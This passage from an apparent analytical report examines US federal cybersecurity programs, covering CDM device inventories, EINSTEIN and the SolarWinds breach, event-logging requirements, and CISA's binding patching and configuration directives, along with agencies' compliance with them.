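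GAO made four recommendations in 2025, and Homeland Security accepted them all. The department promised to offer the remaining willing agencies a way to share their endpoint detection data with CISA by January 30, 2026, and to finish work on data quality and a cloud strategy by April 30. It also promised to issue strategies for network security and data protection by June 30 and a roadmap for those two areas by December 31.

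In May 2026, GAO still listed all four recommendations as open, three of them past Homeland Security's own target dates. GAO said it had not received enough evidence to close them, so the department may have done more than it had documented. The department had completed an initial design for cloud monitoring and hoped to begin early rollouts by the end of September if the budget allowed.

Homeland Security objected to one part of the recommendation on data quality, the request for milestones, arguing that the work of keeping data accurate never ends. That is true in general, because inventories go out of date as soon as devices change. But removing duplicate records is a specific job, and Homeland Security had told agencies and integrators to fix the problem of multiple identifiers as early as March 2019. It could set a date for bringing duplicates below a certain share of records and still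 treat accuracy as a continuing task.

An emergency in October 2025 showed why gaps in an inventory matter. F5, a company whose products include devices that distribute incoming traffic among servers, disclosed that a foreign state had gained long-term access to its systems. CISA ordered agencies to find and patch their F5 products. According to CyberScoop's *F5 vulnerability highlights weak points in DHS’s CDM program*, CISA knew that agencies had thousands of these products but not where each one was, and the order was partly meant to find out.

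Sean Connelly, who worked at CISA for 11 years, told CyberScoop that CDM initially focused on agencies' internal networks. F5 devices often sit at the edge, between the agency and the internet, and many edge devices run proprietary software on which agencies can't install a sensor. Counting every device equally will understate the danger, because the devices CDM is most likely to miss are among hackers' favorite targets.

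CDM also has gaps in its coverage of cloud services. Matt House, the program's manager, said in 2024 that "we are largely blind" when using existing CDM tools on some of them. In GAO's survey, five agencies said CDM did not help them manage their cloud assets at all. House also said that not every agency could identify and monitor all the hardware on its own premises.

Everyone CyberScoop interviewed nonetheless praised the program. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, said it had sped up the inventories that agencies carry out after an emergency order. Several of those interviewed now work for security companies, which may want to stay on good terms with a large federal buyer. But Hartman's point is plausible, since an agency that has already listed most of its devices has fewer left to find.

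House was more upbeat in June 2026, when he said that CDM had brought all agencies onto its dashboard and completed its support for deploying endpoint detection, MeriTalk reported. Connecting every agency is an achievement, but some devices may still be missing from the dashboard or recorded incorrectly.

The White House has sought more money for CDM while shrinking CISA, the agency that runs it. For fiscal year 2026, it requested $410 million for the program, an increase of $66 million, according to GovWin's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2026 Budget Request Highlights*. Its fiscal year 2027 request included $66 million more for CDM purchases but would cut CISA's total funding by $386 million and eliminate 867 positions, Cybersecurity Dive reported. These figures are requests rather than approved funding, and the two increases may be the same $66 million requested twice. In *A Review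 of the Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Homeland Security Secretary Mullin and Deputy Secretary Edgar (2026) told Congress that the CDM money would buy advanced tools for monitoring and reporting.

More tools would help with the cloud and perhaps with edge devices. They would do less for the problems agencies mentioned most often in 2025, which were bad data, upkeep costs and turnover among program staff. Many of CISA's proposed cuts fall on unrelated work, such as election security and chemical plants, but a smaller CISA could still find it harder to write the missing guidance and help agencies correct their data.

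CISA is also reconsidering how it buys security software. In August 2026 it asked companies for ideas on managing about $600 million a year in purchases under a single contract, according to SC Media's *CISA explores single contract for cybersecurity software purchases* (2026). Agencies had told GAO that they wanted CISA to negotiate prices for all agencies and match license renewals to the federal budget calendar, and a single contract could make both easier. CISA is also replacing CDM's approved product list with a new list and a catalog of technical capabilities.

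The following month, CDM's deputy program manager, Richard Grabowski, said "we have to get faster" (Starks, 2026, *What's next for CISA's CDM program*). He wants to automate more routine work so that specialists can concentrate on new threats. At the same event, Mike Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, said the government should specify the results it wants and let companies compete over how to achieve them. That could keep CDM from locking in tools that soon become outdated, as long as the government can measure the results. Measuring many of them would require accurate device counts, which 16 of the 23 agencies were still struggling to produce in 2025.

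## Intruder detection, SolarWinds and event logs

An agency with a good inventory knows which machines belong on its network, but to catch an intruder it also has to watch what those machines do. Civilian agencies have done this partly through EINSTEIN, a shared system that CISA runs. In 2020 Russian intelligence got past EINSTEIN through an update to trusted SolarWinds software. Some agencies had kept too few records for investigators to work out what happened next.

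### Matching traffic against a list

EINSTEIN monitors traffic where an agency's network meets the internet. Homeland Security built the first version in 2003 to record which addresses were exchanging data. It later added signatures, which are descriptions of things seen in earlier attacks, such as an internet address that hackers have used or a telltale string of characters in a malicious file. When traffic matches a signature, EINSTEIN sends an alert or, in newer versions, blocks the traffic.

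The method depends on somebody noticing an attack first. Analysts then work out what distinguishes it and add a signature, which gives every participating agency some protection against the same attack. This can work well. After OPM found the intruder in its network in April 2015, Homeland Security loaded the details into EINSTEIN, searched older traffic for them, and discovered that the hackers had also reached OPM personnel records in an Interior Department data center. But EINSTEIN had not caught the intruder at OPM before OPM did.

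EINSTEIN's list of signatures also had gaps. In a 2016 audit, GAO checked 489 known vulnerabilities in common programs such as web browsers and found that EINSTEIN had signatures for only 29 of them, or 6 percent. GAO recommended that Homeland Security look into also detecting departures from a network's normal behavior. Secrecy can also delay additions to the list. In December 2023, GAO reported that 14 of 24 agencies had trouble using threat information because it was classified. An analyst who sees a hostile address on a classified network can't simply copy it to the unclassified network that needs protecting.

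### A trusted update

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors and manages the devices on a network. Many federal agencies used it. According to GAO's January 2022 report, which cites SolarWinds' chief executive, intruders entered the company's network as early as January 2019. GAO's later audit gives September 2019. The US government identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

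The Russian intruders added malicious code to Orion before SolarWinds packaged and signed its updates, and customers began downloading the tainted versions in March 2020. Nearly 18,000 customers received one, but the intruders followed up on only a small fraction of them. In February 2021, the White House said the intruders had penetrated nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022) also gives the figure of nine agencies.

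EINSTEIN did not stop the update because it came from SolarWinds' real servers with the company's real digital signature, and the malicious code was too new to match anything on its list of known threats. The code then contacted its operators at internet addresses that nobody had yet reported as hostile. Even an agency that had adopted EINSTEIN perfectly would have let the update through, so the failure is better evidence of the technology's limits than of how quickly agencies adopted it. CISA officials told GAO in May 2022 that EINSTEIN was effective against known threats, and that they were modernizing it to keep up with new threats and with agencies' growing use of cloud services.

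A simpler precaution, using a firewall to block all outgoing connections from the Orion servers, could have worked. In a June 2021 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CISA agreed that this would have neutralized the malicious code and said that some organizations had protected themselves this way. It cautioned that this wasn't practical for everyone. An agency has to know what each server needs to contact before it can block the rest, and many agencies had trouble listing their servers.

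The security company FireEye discovered the campaign in December 2020 because it was a victim. Its staff noticed that an employee's account had a second phone registered for multifactor authentication, asked the employee about it, and learned that the phone belonged to someone else. On December 8, FireEye announced that hackers had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defenses. Five days later, it published an account of the tainted updates, about eight and a half months after customers began installing them. CISA ordered agencies to disconnect the affected software the same day.

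Other technology and security companies did no better than the agencies. Microsoft found that the intruders had viewed some of its source code. Malwarebytes and Mimecast, which both sell security products, reported intrusions by the same group. Malwarebytes didn't use Orion, and the hackers reached some of its email by another route. Since security companies also missed the intruders, the breach itself is poor evidence that agencies were behind the private sector, and the agencies' record-keeping and response are better evidence.

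### The Justice Department's early warning

The Justice Department came across the campaign six months before FireEye did. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in April 2023 that in late May 2020 the department noticed unusual traffic between a server running a trial version of Orion and an unfamiliar system on the internet. The department brought in Mandiant, which FireEye then owned, and consulted Microsoft. SolarWinds' engineers looked for a flaw in their code but couldn't find one. The inquiry wound down that summer, and the department later bought Orion.

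A Justice Department spokesperson confirmed the incident to *Wired*, so the report that the department saw suspicious traffic months early is reliable. But the department hadn't understood what it had found. It didn't learn until December 24, 2020, after FireEye's disclosure, that the intruders had been in its email system. They may have accessed about 3 percent of its mailboxes.

The department's security staff did well to spot odd behavior that EINSTEIN's list could not have flagged and to take it to some of the best investigators available. The follow-up was weaker. The department says it told CISA at the time, but one unexplained server didn't lead to a search for similar traffic at other agencies. If agencies had kept comparable records of their servers' outgoing connections, and CISA had been able to search them together, CISA would have had a fair chance of seeing the same pattern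 elsewhere, though this is a guess because the intruders took care to make their traffic look ordinary.

### What investigators couldn't reconstruct

When GAO reviewed the response, officials told it that working with private companies had made the government more efficient, and that a central forum for agencies and companies had improved coordination. They also said that sharing information among agencies was often slow and difficult. Agencies had preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

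An agency without logs may not be able to tell which files an intruder took. It also can't be sure that the intruder has gone. In 2014, OPM expelled one hacker and wrongly believed that its network was clean.

Official reporting of the SolarWinds breach was also patchy. According to SC Magazine, 19 agencies did not report it as a "major incident", a category OMB defines. Two of them said they had found no compromised systems or data, but 16 gave no explanation. Many of the 19 were probably right not to report one, since the Russians had penetrated only nine agencies. But without an explanation, an outsider can't distinguish an agency that searched its logs and found nothing from one that had few logs to search.

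GAO found that 18 of the 23 large civilian agencies wrote reports on the lessons of the breach, and that 14 of those reports identified changes to make in areas such as incident response, logging and patching. In May 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which required OMB to set logging requirements for the whole civilian government.

### Four tiers of logging

OMB's requirements followed on August 27, 2021, in *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*, by its acting director, Shalanda Young (2021). The memo, known as M-21-31, sorted logs by how useful they are for detecting threats, from criticality 0 (the most useful) to criticality 3. It then placed each agency in one of four tiers:

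- **Tier 0, not effective:** the agency has not fully met the requirements for the most useful logs.
- **Tier 1, basic:** it has met those requirements. The deadline was August 2022.
- **Tier 2, intermediate:** it also keeps the logs at criticality 1 and 2. The deadline was February 2023.
- **Tier 3, advanced:** it keeps all the required logs and has automated some of its monitoring and response. The deadline was August 2023.

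The basic tier was more demanding than its name suggests. The logs it required, rated Criticality 0, covered logins, changes to accounts, firewalls, remote connections, Windows, Apple and Linux computers, and the main commercial cloud services. Agencies had to record times in a prescribed format, protect the logs from tampering and forward them to a central system almost immediately. They had to keep most logs for two and a half years, the first 12 months in storage that staff could search easily and the next 18 in cheaper "cold" storage.

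An agency reached a tier only if it and all of its components met every requirement of that tier. A department with twenty bureaus would be at tier 0 if one bureau missed a tier 1 requirement, even if the other nineteen kept perfect logs.

By the final deadline, only three of the 23 large civilian agencies had reached tier 3: the Agriculture Department, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. GAO found three more at tier 1, none at tier 2 and 17 at tier 0. The tier 0 agencies included the Department of Homeland Security, which contains CISA, the agency that was supposed to advise other agencies on logging.

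Agencies gave GAO practical reasons for this. Seventeen cited a lack of money or other resources, 17 cited a need for more storage, and 12 cited older systems or gaps in their technology. One official said his agency would need more than nine years to comply, or enough extra money to hire contractors. Another said his agency collected over 7 terabytes of logs a day, which it kept for a year, and would have to collect 70 terabytes a day to comply.

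In that last example, storing seven terabytes a day for a year takes about 2,600 terabytes. Storing seventy a day for the standard 30 months would take about 64,000, or 25 times as much, if the agency had to keep all of it. The agency would also need people and software to search the data. One official expected to have to triple the team that handles it.

### Endpoint detection over the same two years

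Agencies did much better with endpoint detection and response. Unlike EINSTEIN, this software can react to what a program does after it arrives, so it has some chance of catching an attack no one has seen before. The 2021 executive order required agencies to adopt it, and OMB later told them to cover at least 80 percent of their government-furnished equipment by the end of September 2023. According to GAO, a month before the deadline 16 of the 23 agencies reported that they had reached 80 percent, and all 23 had chosen a product and started deploying it.

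The same agencies were failing at event logs, with the same leaders and much the same staff shortages, so some of the difference must lie in the two tasks. An agency can buy endpoint detection as a finished product and install it on one computer after another, whereas collecting logs means getting data out of hundreds of different systems, some of them decades old. CISA also helped pay for endpoint detection, setting aside $257 million of its pandemic relief money for this and for CDM. The president's fiscal year 2023 budget requested another $73 million to extend endpoint detection. Agencies had to find most of the money for log storage themselves.

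The scoring also differed. Sixteen agencies passed on intruder detection because the threshold was 80 percent. If OMB had required the software on every computer in every bureau, far fewer would have passed, perhaps none. In logging, one agency had met 98 percent of the requirements for the basic tier and was still at tier 0.

Agencies reported the endpoint figure themselves, using the same unreliable device counts that caused problems for CDM. Computers missing from the inventory are probably less likely to have the software than those listed.

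### How the State Department caught an intruder

In the summer of 2023, just before the final logging deadline, one agency used its logs to detect a serious intrusion. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to China had obtained one of the company's digital signing keys and used it to read email in its cloud service. They got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, at 22 organizations, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

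The State Department detected the summer 2023 intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written their own alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The alert went off in mid-June, about a month after the intrusion began, and the department notified Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and outside experts, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

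The alert relied on a log of who had opened which emails. At the time, Microsoft provided this log only to customers who paid for a more expensive license. The State Department had paid, but some other victims had not, so they lacked the log. After the intrusion, Microsoft agreed to include more logs at no extra charge. Federal News Network reported that Microsoft and CISA tested the expanded logs with a handful of agencies in 2024 before extending them to all agencies.

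Two months after it caught the hackers, the State Department was at tier 0, "not effective".

### A sound standard or a bad one?

When OMB rescinded M-21-31 in May 2026, Vought acknowledged that the memo had improved agencies' basic capabilities. But he said some requirements had proved impractical and too costly for most agencies, such as storing vast amounts of data "without clear utility". He gave no cost figures, though what agencies had told GAO about storage supports this claim. Federal News Network adds that agencies needed advanced new tools to make sense of the data they were collecting.

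GAO had taken a different view in 2023. It acknowledged the agencies' difficulties but said that reaching the tiers was essential, and it recommended that 19 agencies do so.

The three agencies that succeeded are evidence that the others could have done better. Two of them are small, but Agriculture is a large department with many bureaus. Its officials credited work they had already done under a 2018 OMB memo on consolidating security operations centers, the teams that monitor an agency's networks. Other departments could also have done more of that work in time. The standard also required the right logs. Its list of the most useful ones included Microsoft's "Unified Audit Logs (w/ Advanced Audit Features)", the premium package that contained the State Department's mailbox log. Any agency that had met the basic tier on time would have had that log ten months before the hackers were caught.

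The State Department is also the best evidence against the standard. It was in the same tier as an agency that kept hardly any logs, even though it had just used its logs to find an intrusion that Microsoft had missed. Inspectors general found differences between agencies in the same tier. In fiscal year 2022, they rated 15 of the 23 agencies at level 4 or higher for incident handling. A year later, nine of those 15 were at tier 0 for logs, including the Justice Department, which had received the top rating of 5.

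The tiers were still somewhat informative. All six agencies beyond tier 0 were among the 15 that inspectors general rated highly, which would happen only about one time in 20 if the two measures were unrelated. The tiers apparently identified some of the best agencies but grouped all the others together at tier 0.

The timetable was also unrealistic. Young gave agencies 60 days, until late October 2021, to estimate their costs. Agencies normally send OMB their budget requests in September, so most would have written their requests for fiscal year 2023 before finishing the estimates. Even if they added the money in time, it would not have arrived until October 2022, after the deadline for the basic tier.

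But this excuse gets weaker with time. By May 2026, 33 months after the deadline, agencies had been through several more budgets, and 19 had still not demonstrated compliance. GAO listed all 19 of its logging recommendations as open because the agencies had not provided enough evidence to close them. Some may have come close, or complied without documenting it, so the open recommendations don't establish how many agencies were at each tier.

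The standard required mostly the right logs, but it made agencies keep too many of them for too long, and its scoring method was flawed. The scoring and the timetable explain much of the agencies' very poor results in 2023, but not why ten agencies could not give GAO a date for reaching the top tier, or why so little had changed on paper by 2026. OMB is also partly to blame, because it should have had the agencies' own cost estimates by the end of 2021 but left the rule in place for more than four years after that.

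### The 2026 rule

The goals of the new order, M-26-14, are for agencies to spot suspicious activity as it happens and to keep enough data to investigate afterward. Agencies may leave logs where they are, as long as the main security team can access them. Agencies report the percentage of their systems at each level, so one bad system no longer reduces the whole agency's score to zero. A system's weakest element still determines that system's score.

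The new levels also take the inventory into account. To reach the advanced level, an agency must inventory at least 90 percent of a system's devices and software and have usable logs from 90 percent of those inventoried. An agency that barely met both targets would have usable logs from 81 percent of the system's devices and software (0.9 × 0.9).

| Level | Share of assets in the inventory | Share of the inventory with usable logs | Lowest share of all assets with logs | Minimum storage |
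|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 35% | 6 months |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 64% | 12 months |
| 3 (advanced) | 90% | 90% | 81% | 12 months, 3 of them searchable |
| 4 (optimal) | 95% | 95% | 90% | 12 months, 6 of them searchable |

The order's minimum requirements include keeping logs searchable for six months, but an agency can reach the advanced level with only three months. The order also doesn't specify what share of an agency's systems must reach each level by the deadline, so agencies and auditors may disagree about who has complied.

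The biggest saving comes from cutting the storage period from 30 months to 12. Twelve months should be enough for many investigations, but with little to spare. The second OPM intruder went unnoticed for 343 days, so a 12-month log of the original login would have been about three weeks from expiring when OPM found the first sign of the intruder. In the SolarWinds case, logs from the first tainted updates would have survived until FireEye's disclosure but would have begun to expire in March 2021, while agencies were still investigating. An agency that suspects a breach before its logs expire can preserve them by copying them immediately.

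Reactions to the change were mixed. In CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026), John Harmon of Elastic, which sells log-search software, praised the flexibility it gives agencies. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that OMB had scrapped the old rule before the new guidance was ready, which gave agencies a reason not to budget for logging for six months or more. Leiserson had worked on cybersecurity in the Biden White House, but his criticism is fair. Agencies had no coverage target to meet for almost seven months, and OMB could have avoided this by keeping the old requirements for the most useful logs until the new ones took effect.

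CISA published the guidance on August 20, 2026, the day it was due, and Edwards reported that agencies' plans were due on November 18. Counting from August 20, agencies must reach level 1 by December 18, 2026, level 2 by February 16, 2027 and level 3 by July 6, 2027. There are no public coverage figures yet, and GAO has not confirmed what any of the 19 agencies has done under the new rule. The later deadlines may also change, because CISA has to reconsider its guidance at least once a year, and agencies have 120 days after each update to reach the advanced level again.

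## Binding directives with deadlines

OMB gave agencies one to two years to reach its logging tiers. For more urgent problems, such as a flaw that attackers are already using, CISA can issue a binding operational directive (BOD) with a deadline of weeks or days. CISA has had the same weak enforcement powers for every directive, but agencies have followed some far better than others.

### How a directive works

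One provision of FISMA authorizes the Secretary of Homeland Security to write directives that carry out OMB's policies, and another requires agencies to comply, according to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026). Directives don't apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems. They do cover systems that a contractor runs for an agency, but they bind only the agency. The contractor has to comply only if its contract requires it, so agencies must check their contracts and may have to amend them, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

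CISA's *BOD 22-01*, issued in November 2021 and numbered for fiscal year 2022, has a typical structure. It gave agencies 60 days to update their procedures, set deadlines for fixing flaws, and required agencies to report their progress through the CDM dashboard. Agencies that weren't yet using the dashboard had to file updates through an older reporting system. CISA had to send a yearly status report to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the director of OMB and the White House's National Cyber Director.

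CISA doesn't grant waivers. If an agency can't fix a device in time, it is supposed to take the device off its network or isolate it. There is still some room to negotiate, because CISA asks agencies with unusual difficulties to discuss other protections and a likely completion date with it.

BOD 22-01 required agencies to report their status but set no penalty for lateness, as SecurityWeek noted. CISA can offer help, keep asking agencies to comply, and describe the problem in its yearly report. OMB has more leverage because it reviews agencies' budget requests, and the 2015 cyber sprint showed how much its attention can achieve. But OMB has to decide that a particular directive is worth the effort.

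### Patching by severity, then by evidence of attacks

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and a patch is an update that fixes it. Publicly known vulnerabilities get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. By the time of BOD 22-01, there were more than 160,000 CVEs. No large organization patches them all at once, so a patching rule has to set priorities.

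BOD 19-02, issued in April 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical security flaws in their internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. CISA found the flaws by scanning the systems from outside. The 2015 directive that BOD 19-02 replaced had allowed 30 days for critical flaws. GAO reported in 2020 that, over four years, agencies had fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 such flaws within 30 days, or roughly 70 percent. That is a respectable result for a new requirement, but about 1,100 serious flaws stayed exposed to the internet for more than a month.

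Severity scores estimate how much damage a flaw could do and how easy it is to exploit. The basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting it. CISA found that attackers had used less than 4 percent of all known vulnerabilities, and that many of the "critical" ones were so complex that nobody had ever seen them exploited. Meanwhile, attackers were combining flaws with lower scores, using one to get into a network and another to gain more control.

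BOD 22-01 therefore created a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence shows that attackers are using it, and there is a clear way to fix it. Agencies had two weeks to fix each new entry, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021, and CISA could shorten either period in an emergency. Unlike the 2019 directive, BOD 22-01 also covered devices inside an agency's network.

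The catalog clearly improved how agencies decided what to patch, but two weeks was a long time to leave a flaw open. By CISA's figures, attackers had begun using 42 percent of the exploited flaws by the day they became public, and half within two days. CISA aims to list a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it, and the two-week deadline for agencies starts only when the flaw is listed. An agency could therefore meet every deadline and still leave a flaw open for two weeks after CISA knew attackers were using it.

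### Four questions and a three-day deadline

On June 10, 2026, CISA replaced both directives with BOD 26-04. The deadline now depends on four yes-or-no questions:

1. Can someone outside the agency reach the device over the internet?
2. Is the flaw in the catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities?
3. Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Would the attack give total control of the device, as opposed to partial control?

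CISA publishes its answers to the last three for every CVE number. The agency has to answer the first itself, since only the agency knows where it has put each device. DePinto and Wang, in *How CISA’s BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, list the deadlines for all 16 combinations, which fit into a smaller table:

| Device and flaw | Automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Not automatable, partial control |
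|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed device, exploited flaw | 3 days and a check | 3 days | 3 days and a check | 14 days |
| Exposed device, no known attacks | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Internal device, exploited flaw | 3 days and a check | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Internal device, no known attacks | 60 days | 60 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

The three-day rule applies to any flaw with at least three of the four attributes, according to Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. The table confirms this. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the device, which could be years away.

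The "check" is a forensic triage, a quick investigation of whether an intruder has already used the flaw. Patching fixes the flaw but doesn't remove an intruder who is already in the system. According to Inside Privacy's summary of CISA's guidance, staff should identify the affected systems within two hours of the listing. By hour 24, they should have saved the evidence, applied the critical patches and begun to contain any intruder. They should then analyze the evidence and write a report by hour 72. They have to collect the evidence before patching because the contents of a computer's memory disappear when it loses power.

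Suppose a vendor announces a flaw in its web server software and releases a patch the same day. An attacker could automate the attack and take total control of the server, but nobody has seen an attack yet. An agency runs the software on two machines, a public site for grant applications and an internal test server. The public server has three of the four attributes, so the agency has three days to patch it. The test server has only two, so the agency has 60 days to patch it.

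Ten days later, attackers start using the flaw and CISA adds it to the catalog. The test server now has three attributes as well. The agency has three days left to fix it instead of 50, and must also check it for intruders.

An agency can also lengthen a deadline by reducing the risk. If it had taken the grants site off the public internet on the first day, that server would also have had a 60-day deadline until the listing. This incentive is sensible, but it makes the first question very important, because an agency that mistakenly records a public server as internal gives itself 60 days to fix a flaw that it should fix in three. Agencies must therefore identify and tag every device that outsiders can reach and confirm their list of internet addresses each quarter (CISA, 2026), though many of them had trouble with the simpler task of counting their devices.

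### Faster attacks and the case for three days

CISA cited attackers' use of artificial intelligence as one reason for the change. The directive warns that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. An attacker can compare the patched software with the old version to find what the patch fixed, and AI can speed up that work. Butera told reporters that defenders "cannot afford to take weeks to patch systems that can be autonomously exploited", Satter (2026) reported for Reuters in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*. Butera called the directive an initial step against the new models' abilities.

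CISA's earlier figures show that many attacks came within two days even in 2021, so there was a good case for a shorter deadline before AI became a serious factor. AI strengthens that case. It may also make some of CISA's answers out of date, because a flaw that takes a skilled person to exploit today may be automatable in a few months. FedRAMP, the program that certifies commercial cloud services for federal use, has been more cautious. FedRAMP (2026) told cloud companies to assume that an attacker can automate the exploitation of any flaw unless the companies have evidence to the contrary.

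It is less clear whether agencies can meet the new deadlines. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA tested the rules on data from one large agency and found that about 1 percent of its vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, while 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. Butera argued that deferring the minor flaws would free up time for the urgent ones. He was confident that agencies could manage three days despite recent cuts to their staff and budgets, and said this was why CISA hadn't chosen 24 hours.

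That is plausible, but the test covered a single agency, and 1 percent can still be a lot of work. An agency with 500,000 unpatched flaws across its computers would have 5,000 to fix in three days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalog, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and said he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up. The law firm Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It also pointed out that the guidance provides no solution for flaws that have no patch or that attackers are using before CISA lists them.

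Beardsley's doubts deserve some weight because he knows how often CISA adds urgent entries. But agencies had 180 days to prepare, and the full timetable becomes binding only on December 7, 2026, so there are no compliance figures for it yet.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

CISA used a three-day deadline even before the full timetable took effect. On October 20, 2026, news spread of two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. The flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) reports that CISA urged everyone the next day to patch immediately but said it had not seen any attacks. CISA added the flaws to the catalog on the evening of Monday, October 26, and ordered civilian agencies to patch them by Thursday.

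CISA wouldn't describe the attacks. A spokesperson pointed to its rule that "active exploitation" includes failed attempts (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*). The extent of successful attacks remained unclear (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*). CISA was probably right not to wait for confirmed victims, since by that Sunday several experts had worked out how to exploit the flaws.

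Agencies had nine days, not three, counting from the first alarm. Even without the listing, the full timetable would have given a public server a deadline of three days if CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack, and 14 days if not. The new rules could therefore bring the patch forward by most of a week in a similar case.

It is hard to tell how well agencies complied. Greig reported that it was unclear how many federal systems use PHP, and without that number nobody outside the government can calculate the share that agencies patched in time.

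### Forged email and public scores

Compliance with an earlier directive was much easier to observe. In October 2017, a year before its cybersecurity branch became CISA, the Department of Homeland Security issued BOD 18-01 on websites and email. Agencies had 120 days to encrypt the connections to all their public websites, which stops an eavesdropper from reading or altering what a visitor sees. They had a year to make it much harder to forge email from their addresses.

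Without safeguards, a scammer can easily forge the sender's address on an email, including an address at the tax agency. A standard called DMARC lets the owner of a domain, such as irs.gov, publish an instruction for receiving mail servers to deliver, send to spam or reject messages that fail an authenticity check. BOD 18-01 required agencies to publish an instruction within 90 days and to choose "reject" within a year.

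When the directive came out, about a fifth of federal domains had any DMARC instruction. By the deadline in October 2018, about three-quarters had the strictest setting, according to counts by Agari. Agari sells email security, so it had an interest in promoting DMARC, but anyone could check its numbers because the instructions are public. The directive also sped up the encryption of websites, but OMB had already ordered that in 2015, with a deadline at the end of 2016. The email figures are therefore a better test of the directive's effect.

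A quarter of domains still missed the deadline. But compliance rose from a fifth or less to about three-quarters in one year, which is among the fastest changes in the federal record and faster than the growth in card logins before the cyber sprint, which was ten percentage points a year. Part of the increase in compliance was easy, because a domain that never sends email can reject everything without the risk of blocking real messages.

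### The cloud settings that most agencies missed

BOD 25-01, issued in December 2024, had a far worse result. Many agencies now keep their email, documents and video meetings in commercial cloud services, where one wrong setting can let an outsider in. After SolarWinds, CISA had started the Secure Cloud Business Applications (SCuBA) project, which publishes recommended settings and tools for checking them. The directive made many of these settings mandatory by June 2025, partly in response to recent incidents involving misconfigured systems, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Issues Binding Operational Directive for Improved Cloud Security*.

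Homeland Security's inspector general published an audit of the directive, report OIG-26-30, on September 23, 2026. At the deadline, 88 of 102 agencies (86 percent) had not put every mandatory policy in place, according to *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026). In February 2026, 78 agencies (76 percent) still lacked at least one. The missing policies included blocking outdated login methods, protecting personal information and enforcing multifactor authentication, which Executive Order 14028 had required years earlier.

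The inspector general wrote that compliance "had not improved" by February. This is slightly harsh, because the number of agencies falling short had dropped by ten. But ten agencies in eight months is very slow. It comes to 1.25 a month, and at that pace the other 78 would need:

78 ÷ 1.25 = 62.4 months, or a little over five years

The last agency would then finish in the spring of 2031, almost six years after the deadline.

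This illustrates how slow the pace was and is not a forecast, since two counts can't show whether the pace is rising or falling. A different assumption gives a very different answer. About 11 percent of the agencies that had missed the deadline caught up over those eight months. If 11 percent of the remaining agencies caught up in every later eight-month period, half of the 78 would still fall short almost four years later, and the last few would take decades. Progress could slow like this if the agencies with the easiest systems finished first.

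Progress could also be much faster than either calculation implies. A government shutdown closed agencies for about six weeks of that period. Some of the 78 may have had only one or two settings left, and a serious breach or pressure from OMB could lead many of them to comply at once, as happened with card logins in 2015. CISA may also change the mandatory settings, which could raise or lower the count.

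### Why the results differed

The inspector general blamed the poor result on CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives, but the differences between this task and the 2017 email task matter more. Agencies made rapid progress on email even though Homeland Security had no more power then.

BOD 25-01 required dozens of settings, compared with a few on each domain under BOD 18-01, and the audit, like the old logging tiers, gave no credit for partial compliance. If an agency has a 96 percent chance of getting each of 50 settings right, independently of the others, its chance of getting all 50 right is 0.96 to the power of 50, or about 13 percent. That is close to the 14 percent of agencies that complied on time. Real mistakes aren't independent, since a neglected system tends to have many of them. But the calculation shows that the compliance rate can be very low even if agencies got most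 of the settings right.

Another difference is that the email figures count domains, while the cloud figures count whole agencies. An agency with ten domains, nine of them set to reject forgeries, adds nine successes to the email count but would have failed under the cloud directive's scoring. The gap between 75 percent and 14 percent therefore exaggerates how much better agencies followed the earlier directive. The slow progress after June 2025 is stronger evidence of a real problem, because by then agencies knew which settings they lacked.

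Outside checks probably helped the email directive a great deal. Anyone could look up a domain's instruction, so companies and journalists could publish scores and an agency couldn't overstate its progress. CISA could also scan for the flaws covered by its 2019 patching directive without relying on agencies' own reports. The public can't see the settings inside an agency's cloud account, and more than a year passed between the cloud deadline and the publication of an audit showing how many agencies had missed it.

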